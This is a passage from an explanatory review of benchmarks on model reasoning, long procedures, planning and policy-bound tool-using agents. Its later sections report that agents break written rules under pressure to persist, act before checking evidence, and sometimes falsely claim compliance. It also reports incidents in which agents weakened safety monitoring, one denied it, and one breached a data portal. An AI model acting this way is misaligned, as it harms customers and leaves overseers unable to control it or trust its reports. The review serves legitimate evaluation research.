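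GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was describing a consequence without explaining how it would come about. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. Another fault was drifting back towards the real world, which affected 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the others'.

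These scores agreed fairly well with human judgments (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human judges). But people can't observe a world without smartphones either, so their agreement doesn't show that an answer is true. The check on causal links measures whether an explanation is coherent, so a coherent but false explanation could still score highly on it. A brief answer could also lose marks for leaving out steps that the model would have supplied if asked.

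GPT-5.5 scored 95% on CLadder and 65 on these questions, but the two scales are too different to show how much harder it is to reason without a stated graph. Yang and colleagues' what-if questions allow a more direct comparison. Qwen3 scored 87 at identifying the cause, which the text usually states, and 73 at identifying the intermediate step, which a reader often has to infer. Finding unstated causes therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from reasoning with stated ones. Success on stated graphs is evidence that a model can work out consequences once it has the right causes, but weak evidence that it will find those causes. A better test would ask the same counterfactual twice, once with the causal relations stated and once without.

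### Models' predictions of their own answers

Counterfactuals about a language model are unusually easy to check. If a model predicts that it would have answered differently without a certain sentence in the prompt, a tester can delete that sentence and ask again.

One method has the model rewrite a question so that its own answer would change. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B had to rewrite a word problem about the weight of a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model's own answer wasn't 25 either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also finds such rewrites unreliable. It stresses that the tester should ask the rewritten question in a fresh conversation, because seeing the original answer could bias the model.

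In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used changes that somebody else proposed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 runs. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. A model that understood its own behaviour should be able to predict the effect of the renaming.

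In another test, users described a quarrel, asked who was in the wrong, and added their own opinion. After the model agreed with the user, the researchers asked whether its answer would change if the opinion were removed. The table shows how often each model answered yes. Claude Opus 4.8 also read the other models' conversations and predicted whether their answers would change.

| Who predicts | Whose answer | Says yes when the answer would change | Says yes when it would not |
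|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Its own | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | Its own | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B's | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | Its own | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-397B's | 32% | 3% |

Before training, neither model could distinguish the two kinds of case. Qwen3-8B always predicted that its answer would change, and Qwen3.5-397B always predicted that it wouldn't. The training used tens of thousands of verified predictions about other changes to prompts, so the improvement on this test suggests that the models learned something fairly general about their own behaviour. Neither model used extended reasoning, which might have improved the predictions.

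Strictly speaking, these tests measure the effects of interventions. A model picks its words partly at random, so the researchers compared how often an answer occurred with and without the change. To find out what the model would have written on one particular occasion, they would have had to keep the random choices the same, just as Lena's U stays at 3.

Karvonen and colleagues found that two models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour, even though their own computation produced it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of how both models behaved, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. An earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction, but on a narrower task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training.

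## Experiments with long procedures and planning puzzles

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will still fail most long tasks. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it instead tries every step three times and keeps the majority answer, each step is right 99.97% of the time, and the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time.

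| Steps | One try per step | Majority of three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% |
| 10,000 | practically never | 5% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task can be before a model's chance of success drops to one half. If p is the accuracy per step, the limit is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain too small to notice on a short test can therefore let a model handle tasks ten times as long, which helps explain how METR's time horizons can keep doubling.

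Real errors are often not independent. A model might always get 99 of the 100 steps right but get the remaining one right only 40% of the time, making the same mistake whenever it fails. Its average accuracy would be 99.4%, better than before, but voting would lower its chance of finishing correctly from 40% to 35%, because the wrong answer is more common than the right one. One mistake can also make the next more likely. A model may also correct its own mistakes, which the simple formula ignores.

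### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known experiment on long procedures, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival agent unless her own agent is there too.

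The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less as they neared the point where accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly well below their output limits. In the Tower of Hanoi and checkers puzzles, putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped.

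In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the river puzzles on which the models scored zero had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version of their paper. They noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

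Lawsen's other main objection was that the Hanoi test measured whether models would type out long lists. One model had stopped partway through and written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

The output limit doesn't explain the collapse well. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of room. A wrong move is also a different failure from a list that stops early. Lawsen's programs do show that the models could state a correct procedure, even if they had seen it in many textbooks, but the models failed to carry it out by hand.

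A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the failures on its own either. If every move were equally risky and a typical run went wrong by about move 40, only around half of attempts at the 31-move puzzle would succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so something about the bigger puzzles must have made individual moves less reliable.

### A million moves without a mistake

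In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided the long list by calling GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, separately for each move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. Software then passed the new position to the next call.

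For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring a lead of one vote for each move would almost never produce a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of two would succeed about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any response that was very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and tended to repeat the same errors. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

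The error rate per move hardly changed with more disks. This suggests that Apple's models made errors more because their working grew longer than because of the positions themselves, although the two teams tested different models.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle much more cheaply, but they chose it to study whether a process made of unreliable steps can be reliable. Voting requires somebody to divide the task into small steps, and the model's most common answer to each step has to be right. It doesn't require a checker, such as a proof assistant, that can recognise a right answer. In a trial on 10,000 Hanoi positions, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never both failed on the same position.

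### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting is less suitable for the checkers puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that models made almost no errors on most of the puzzle's moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. They tried a method that predicts eight moves ahead when votes disagree and combines predictions made from neighbouring positions. The table shows how often each method completed the puzzle.

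| Model and checkers per side | One answer per move | Voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers per side but never solved the one with 15, even though it was shorter. The 15-checker puzzle contained positions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, so extra votes didn't correct it. Looking ahead helped because a bad move can lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later. Different models mostly had trouble with different positions, so taking votes from several models might help too.

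### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues studied how an earlier mistake affects later steps. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

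A wrong total on one turn makes the next total wrong, even if the addition is correct. So Sinha and colleagues scored only whether the model had added the right amount. Its accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. Models without reasoning did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models performed well with a long, correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

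This resembles Camassa and Shiller's result, in which models abandoned an instruction after seeing made-up replies that broke it. In both cases the model seems to continue the pattern in its context. Reasoning helped here too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. They apparently worked out each turn without using their previous answers.

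Models could also do much longer calculations within one turn when they used reasoning. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written working, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Majority voting extended the range only slightly, because the votes were on the final answer and not on each addition.

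### Counting

Counting is an even simpler procedure, since the only rule is to add one for each item. According to research summarised in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), children learn the first few numbers separately and then generalise to all the rest. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested whether language models have learned to generalise in a similar way. They asked 126 model variants, with tools switched off, to count the items in lists such as "a, a, a, a". They lengthened the lists until a model's average error reached 5% of the length.

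Every model had a limit, generally far below the amount of text it could accept. Answers were typically exact up to about that limit. Beyond it, they were badly wrong and were often round numbers such as 500. Reasoning variants often used several times as much text but improved little, and some did worse.

Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items and then kept answering 60 or 100. One pattern of activity rose steadily with the number of items and disappeared at the length where the answers failed. Copying internal activity from a run on a list of one length into a run on another changed the model's answer, so this activity influenced the count. They conclude that models, rather like people counting on their fingers, move through a limited series of internal states instead of applying a general counting rule, and guess when the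 states run out.

A limit alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a pocket calculator follows the rules of addition until it runs out of digits, and a person counting silently may lose her place and guess a round number. But several models' limits changed when Dai and Fan used a different letter or separator. Someone who adds one for each item should count x's as accurately as a's, so the change is good evidence that those models, at least under these conditions, lacked a single counter that works for any symbol.

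The counting experiment is weaker evidence about what models can do with written working. The prompts asked for a single number, and a reasoning model could write at length without numbering the items. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that step-by-step reasoning builds a count that direct answers lack, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies how chain-of-thought reasoning improves counting in long texts. A fairer test of the rule would tell the model to write a running total after each item and check every line.

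The internal evidence also varies between experiments. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces miscounting to a failure in how information moves through the network. A model with that problem may hold a usable count that never reaches its answer, whereas Gemma's count seemed to disappear. For now, the safest conclusion may be that counting failures are of more than one kind, as the title of *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) indicates.

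The size of the limit depends partly on how researchers define it. In the revised paper *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Dai and Fan place it at the point where exact answers stop being the majority. By that definition, a model that counts long lists correctly 95% of the time is within its limit, even though it would be too unreliable for counting votes.

### Judging strings by a grammar

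Whereas counting uses one rule many times, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and combine the right rules from a list of hundreds. The rules form a grammar, which defines the allowed strings of symbols. The model is given a grammar and a string and must determine whether the string is allowed. For example, suppose S consists of A followed by B, A can become "red" or "blue", and B can only become "car". The grammar then allows "red car" but not "car red".

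The best of eight models, o3, scored 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63% and o4-mini scored 59%. All of the models were near chance on the largest grammars. They understood the task, since several could describe a sound method and use it on short strings.

A standard method for applying the rules takes about eight times as much work when the string doubles in length. The models' written reasoning grew much more slowly, peaked at roughly a tenth of the permitted length, and then got shorter. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models and found that, as the strings got longer, those models switched from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features such as length. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, but it shortened in the same way, so they probably switched too.

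This makes Apple's finding about shrinking effort more convincing, because the answer in RELIC is just yes or no and the models had no long list of moves to cut short. However, Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, and current models may persist for much longer.

### Making a plan

In all these experiments except the Apple puzzles and RELIC, the model knew in advance what to do at each step. Planning means finding the steps. PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems, includes Blocksworld, in which a robot hand can lift one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One plan is:

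1. Move C to the table.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

The goal requires B to be on C, but putting it there while C is still on A buries A under two blocks. A planner has to consider how each action affects later ones.

Early language models were very bad at planning puzzles. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues titled a 2022 paper "Large language models still can't plan", and for a few years most evidence supported that claim. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that newer models do much better. It uses 360 new problems of eight kinds, many of them far harder than those in PlanBench. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every finished plan without giving them feedback.

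| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The random names replaced every meaningful word, such as "truck" or "drive", without changing the problem's structure. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems with them, so it was relying partly on meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names, which might have let it use remembered methods. But it solved seven fewer problems among those four kinds and seven fewer among the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

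Gemini 3.1 Pro was still far from dependable. It solved all 45 problems of one kind but only 16 of the 45 Rovers problems, of which a conventional planner solved 34. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit and cost a tiny fraction as much.

A model can also hand the search to such a planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had models translate each problem into a formal language. A planner then looked for a solution, a validator reported errors, and the model could revise its translation. These are the success rates on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of which disguise the names:

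| Model | Depots | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Obfuscated logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 21% | 49% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 with planner and validator | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 99% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with planner and validator | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

GPT-5.4 averaged only 28% without a planner, which is suspicious because GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% on the same problems, also without one. The settings may have limited how much GPT-5.4 reasoned. Another language model graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, and it could have rejected valid plans that took a different route. The comparison is good evidence that a planner can make up for a model's bad planning, but it doesn't reliably show how well GPT-5.4 can plan.

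The planner didn't help GPT-5.4 with trips through several cities. The model scored 5% alone and 3% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% both ways. A planner can solve only the problem the model describes. If the description wrongly includes a direct flight from Oslo to Malta, the planner may return a plan that fits the description but relies on a flight that doesn't exist.

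## Agents that use tools under written rules

An airline's system will return an error if an agent tries to book a flight that doesn't exist, but breaking a written rule often produces no error. For example, the agent may have a tool that can change any booking and a policy that forbids changing some of them. Only the agent's own reasoning then keeps it from making a forbidden change.

### One forbidden request

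τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks that introduced pass^k, tests this directly. One of its tasks is the request described earlier, in which a customer wants to change a basic-economy flight and the policy doesn't allow it.

The agent reads the airline's policy in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It has 13 tools for working with a made-up database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of them change the database. The software blocks some mistakes, such as charging a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to avoid others itself, such as charging for the wrong number of bags.

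Another language model, GPT-4, simulates the customer. Its instructions, which the agent doesn't receive, are to ask for a flight to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible, and to be concise. Both models generate text partly at random, so the conversation varies between runs even though the request stays the same.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only outcome that fits both the policy and the customer's wishes. If the customer needed information, such as a price, the program also checks that the agent's messages include it. In Yao and colleagues' example, the customer settles for a cancellation, so the agent should cancel the booking and change nothing else. The agent fails if it refuses to do anything or if it makes the forbidden change, even if it apologises afterwards.

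This method misses some violations. For example, an agent that cancels without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still leaves the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing score may not be enough to show that the agent behaved correctly.

In 2024, GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models Yao and colleagues tested on τ-bench, with an average of 48% across the airline and retail tasks and a pass^8 of under 25% in retail. Leading models now routinely succeed on more than 80% of single attempts at airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to *τ-knowledge* (2026), a post from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. Some of the improvement may come from a better test, since Sierra has corrected tasks whose expected actions were wrong.

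### Misreading, misapplying and setting aside

A failed task doesn't reveal why the agent failed. If it changes the basic-economy booking, there are at least three possible reasons:

- It misread the rule, and took it to allow changes for a fee.
- It misapplied the rule. It knew that basic-economy bookings can't change, but never looked up the fare.
- It set the rule aside. It worked out that the change was forbidden and made it anyway, because the customer wanted it.

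The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Clearer wording might prevent a misreading, and a reminder to look up the fare might prevent a misapplication, but an agent that sets the rule aside already understands the rule and knows the fare.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures on retail tasks. In 20 it used wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, in nine it took the wrong type of action, and in seven it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted to exchange two items. The exchange tool works only once per order, so the policy required the agent to collect all the items to be exchanged before using it. The agent exchanged one item and then couldn't exchange the other. It may have misread the rule or lost track of it, but the final database doesn't show which.

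Deleting the policy from the prompt cut GPT-4o's success rate from 33% to 11% on airline tasks but only from 61% to 57% on retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. Most of its retail successes therefore didn't depend on reading the policy, much as GPT-5-mini could run ordinary programs without seeing the rules of the language.

A policy is a better test when it changes the right answer. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from IBM, includes questions that come with a policy on which sources the agent may consult. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41% of these questions when the policy made no difference to the answer and on 5% when it did. The best of the 11 models succeeded on 17% of the questions where the policy changed the answer. The policy made many of these questions unanswerable, so the low scores may partly reflect a habit of always giving an answer, which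 would still be a failure to apply the rule, though not to understand it.

### Finding the rule among 700 documents

τ-bench puts the whole policy in front of the agent. In a bank, the relevant rules might be spread over hundreds of pages. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added a set of 97 banking tasks with 698 documents on products, procedures and tools. A typical task needs information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. The agent doesn't even start with all its tools, because it has to find some of them in the documents.

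The rules also interact. For example, the bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute open. If a customer asks to open a dispute and then asks for a higher limit, an agent that handles the requests in that order can make the second one impossible.

| When | Best model | One attempt | Four successes in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
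| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Undated | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not given |

The first two rows are Sierra's figures, and ZenML dates the second to May. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard where two other models score within a point of the leader. Artificial Analysis may have used different settings, so the change between the last two rows is less certain than the change between the first two.

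Sierra reports that the chance of four successes in a row more than doubled between March and May. This slightly overstates the improvement, because Shi and colleagues got 13.4% from GPT-5.2 with a different search method. GPT-5.5's 20.6% is far above the 2% expected if all the tasks were equally hard for it. Like GPT-4o in 2024, it was therefore much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

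Even when Shi and colleagues put exactly the right documents in the prompt, so that the agent didn't have to search for them, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 40% of the tasks. With all 698 documents in the prompt, the best score was about 12%. Among the main problems found in a review of failed runs, the most common was inefficient search and unwarranted assumptions, at about 23%. For instance, a customer might ask which account has the best referral bonus, and the agent would assume that she meant credit cards. In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted a customer's claim that her disputes had been approved, although the bank's system still showed them as under review.

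### Whether consistency has risen with accuracy

Agents can succeed more often on average while remaining just as unpredictable. Researchers at Princeton measure average success and predictability separately. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench compares 13 agents on 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The other 24 had faults. In some of them, the answer key required cancelling a flight that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the rules would have failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% on all 50 tasks and 72% on the 26 without known faults.

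The consistency score runs from 0 to 1. It combines how often repeated runs have the same outcome with how similar their steps and use of resources are. Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google gives these results on the 26 tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.81 |

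Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points from the weakest model to the strongest, while consistency hardly changed. Across all 13 agents, the correlation between the two was only about 0.3. The least accurate agent, which was right 32% of the time, scored higher for consistency (0.76) than an agent that was right 78.5% of the time (0.72).

An agent that fails the same tasks every time is perfectly consistent. It may even be easier to use safely than a more accurate agent with scattered failures, because an airline can have a person handle the tasks that the agent always fails. Consistency seems to have risen only slightly with accuracy. With 26 tasks, a small difference between two agents could easily be chance.

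### Acting before checking

Many of the failures on banking tasks came from acting on an assumption. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests when agents do this. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to identify the charge, check its amount, and confirm that it is a duplicate and that the customer is entitled to a refund. An agent that skips these checks but happens to refund the right amount fails, although it would pass a test that only compared the final database with the expected one.

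The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. On tasks that needed one action, the ten model-harness combinations succeeded between 31% and 61% of the time. When agents acted, they did so before they had the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time. When they had all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations took the right action at least 93% of the time.

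So the agents usually applied the rule correctly once they had the facts, and failed mostly because they hadn't collected them. However, forcing an agent to collect the facts might not raise its success rate to 93%, because the runs in which agents gathered everything may have been the easier ones. Agents also stopped too early on tasks where the right result was to investigate and then do nothing.

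Lin and colleagues also removed a decisive record from 43 of the tasks. Three combinations of model and harness still took the action about half the time, although they had nearly always queried the tool that should have returned the record. Their behavior did not clearly change when the prompt included a warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe.

The agents were more cautious when the person making the request claimed that the missing record had been checked and was fine. The DeepSeek agent acted on 23 of the 43 tasks when the request didn't include that claim, and on six when it did. The agent may have found the claim suspicious because it conflicted with what the tool returned, but not seen a missing record alone as a reason to stop.

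### Rules that block the goal

In most of these tasks, an agent can succeed while following the rules. In each of the 97 scenarios in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), however, the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. The scenarios take place in seven invented organisations, with staff directories, internal documents and chat messages. In one, a user asks the agent to pay out research grants, but one payment has only one of the two signatures it needs, and nobody is available to sign. The agent should make the other payments, then stop and report the problem.

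Each scenario has a version in which an internal document contains the rule and one in which the user states it. Lee and colleagues ran both versions with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, the agent was instructed to complete the task, and if it stopped, the harness sent it a reminder to continue, up to six times. Each reminder was labelled as not coming from the user. The table gives the average share of tasks in which 12 openly available models broke the rule.

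| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to persist | With pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The effect of pressure is the clearest evidence in this area that agents set rules aside. The rule, documents and tools were the same in both conditions, so misreading is unlikely to explain the extra violations. In 98% of violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning. One agent noted that a special payment route was only for payments that the bank had returned, then used it to pay the grant that lacked a signature.

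The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. Such explanations may be justifications after the fact, as they may have been for the students in Evans's experiments, but the comparison between the two conditions doesn't depend on them. Half of the extra violations happened before any reminder arrived, so an ordinary instruction to finish the job was apparently enough to cause them.

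The gap between rules in the document and rules from the user is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues attribute it to a preference for rules that arrive with the instructions. But the user also told the agent which items the rule covered, whereas with the document the agent had to work this out from the tools. Some of the gap could therefore come from the agent failing to recognise that the rule applied. Testing a document that names the covered items would help separate the two explanations.

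Rule-breaking also varied widely between models. With the rule in a document and pressure to persist, gpt-oss-120b broke it in 90% of tasks and GLM 5.3 in 1%. The 44% average is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary offices, where most tasks can be completed without breaking any. The experiment included no proprietary models, and each model attempted each task once per condition.

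A performance target can also put pressure on an agent to break rules. *A benchmark for evaluating outcome-driven constraint violations in autonomous AI agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent has to meet a performance indicator that conflicts with rules in its system prompt. Lee and colleagues point out that the agent is given the rules from the start and never has to find them. The benchmark therefore tests more directly whether a target can outweigh a rule, but it omits the search for rules that real work involves.

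Some agents also claimed to have followed rules they had broken. Gemma 4 26B did so in 12 of 20 sampled violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. The models that broke rules most often also tended to admit it least often.

### How scoring methods disagree

A company therefore can't rely on an agent's own report, and it usually has no answer key for conversations with real customers. Many companies have another language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this method with the benchmark's own database comparison on 2,160 airline and retail conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark only 56% of the time, so it was consistently measuring something different from what the benchmark measures.

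In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the judge passed the conversation, which had ended pleasantly.

Two people labelled 120 of the conversations independently, and 11 turned out to contain a forbidden change to the database. The judges did badly on these:

| Method | Forbidden changes it passed, out of 11 |
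|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, with or without the policy | 10 or 11 |
| Stronger judge | 6 |
| Stronger judge with the policy | 0, but it failed most of the correct conversations |
| Simple program | 0 |

The program checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. Its perfect result is less impressive because it learned whether a change was called for from the answer key, which the judges didn't have. It also can't distinguish the right change from a wrong one. Still, the comparison clearly shows how much a judge can miss when it reads a smooth conversation.

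Comparing databases also has a weakness, because an agent can break a rule and still leave the final database correct. Im cites a study by Ella Rabinovich and colleagues of airline conversations in τ²-bench, the 2025 version of the benchmark. Between 8% and 17% of the calls that changed the database were hidden violations of this kind. An agent may, for instance, refund a customer who qualifies without having checked that they do. A single compliance score can't cover both problems, so anyone reporting one should state whether it measures the outcome, the procedure or the impression that the conversation gives.

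### Checking each action in code

A company can check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, instead of judging the agent afterwards. For instance, a program can block every change to a basic-economy ticket, applying the rule the same way whatever the customer wants.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared several safeguards on 50 airline tasks with a GPT 5.4 agent. The agent had to avoid a forbidden change in 24 tasks and make a permitted one in the other 26.

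| Safeguard | Forbidden changes avoided | Permitted changes completed | All tasks, four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 43% | 46% |
| Fixed code checks | 97% | 21% | 52% |
| A model that checks each change | 100% | 44% | 58% |
| A model that follows the whole procedure | 98% | 59% | 62% |

The first two columns of results are for single attempts. The code checks prevented most of the remaining forbidden changes, but the agent completed only half as many permitted ones. Either the checks blocked changes that the policy allows, or the agent gave up or made a mistake after being blocked. The checks could still be worthwhile for an airline if a forbidden change costs it much more than a repeat call from a customer.

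A check can also fail because it has incomplete information. Im tested several gates that examined proposed changes and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In the runs Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary given to them left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved her identity.

Checking actions one at a time can't enforce a rule about the order of a procedure. In telecom support, the agent may have to diagnose a fault, give the customer steps to try, and confirm that they worked, all without changing the company's database, so the program has no action to block. Kang and colleagues converted each policy into a diagram of steps and used a separate model to track each request's progress and give the agent its next step. This raised the share of telecom tasks the agent completed in all four attempts from 19% to 61%.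 With a model that checked only individual changes, the share was 20%.

Keeping track seems to be the important part. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the agent scored 32.5% with the same diagram in its own prompt but no separate model, compared with 67.5% for the full system. It didn't reliably follow the procedure even with all of it in the prompt. The full system needs an extra call to a large model at each turn, and it guides the agent but doesn't strictly prevent any action. GPT 5.4 alone got only 38% on single attempts at the telecom tasks, far below the 80% that Sierra describes as routine, so the gains may be smaller with a better agent or different settings.

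### Incidents in deployed systems

Most evidence from real deployments consists of reports of individual cases. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

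Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier OpenAI technical report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to their summary, agents that OpenAI had trained to be persistent rarely abandoned a task, and when they couldn't solve one, they turned increasingly to methods they weren't allowed to use. This fits the results of *Unfinished-Bench*, where telling agents to persist was enough to increase violations.

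On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These nineteen cases prove that agents break rules outside the laboratory, sometimes with consequences for people who never chose to use the agents. The reports don't give the total number of runs, so they can't be used to calculate how often this happens. They also don't allow a fair comparison with other companies, because a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

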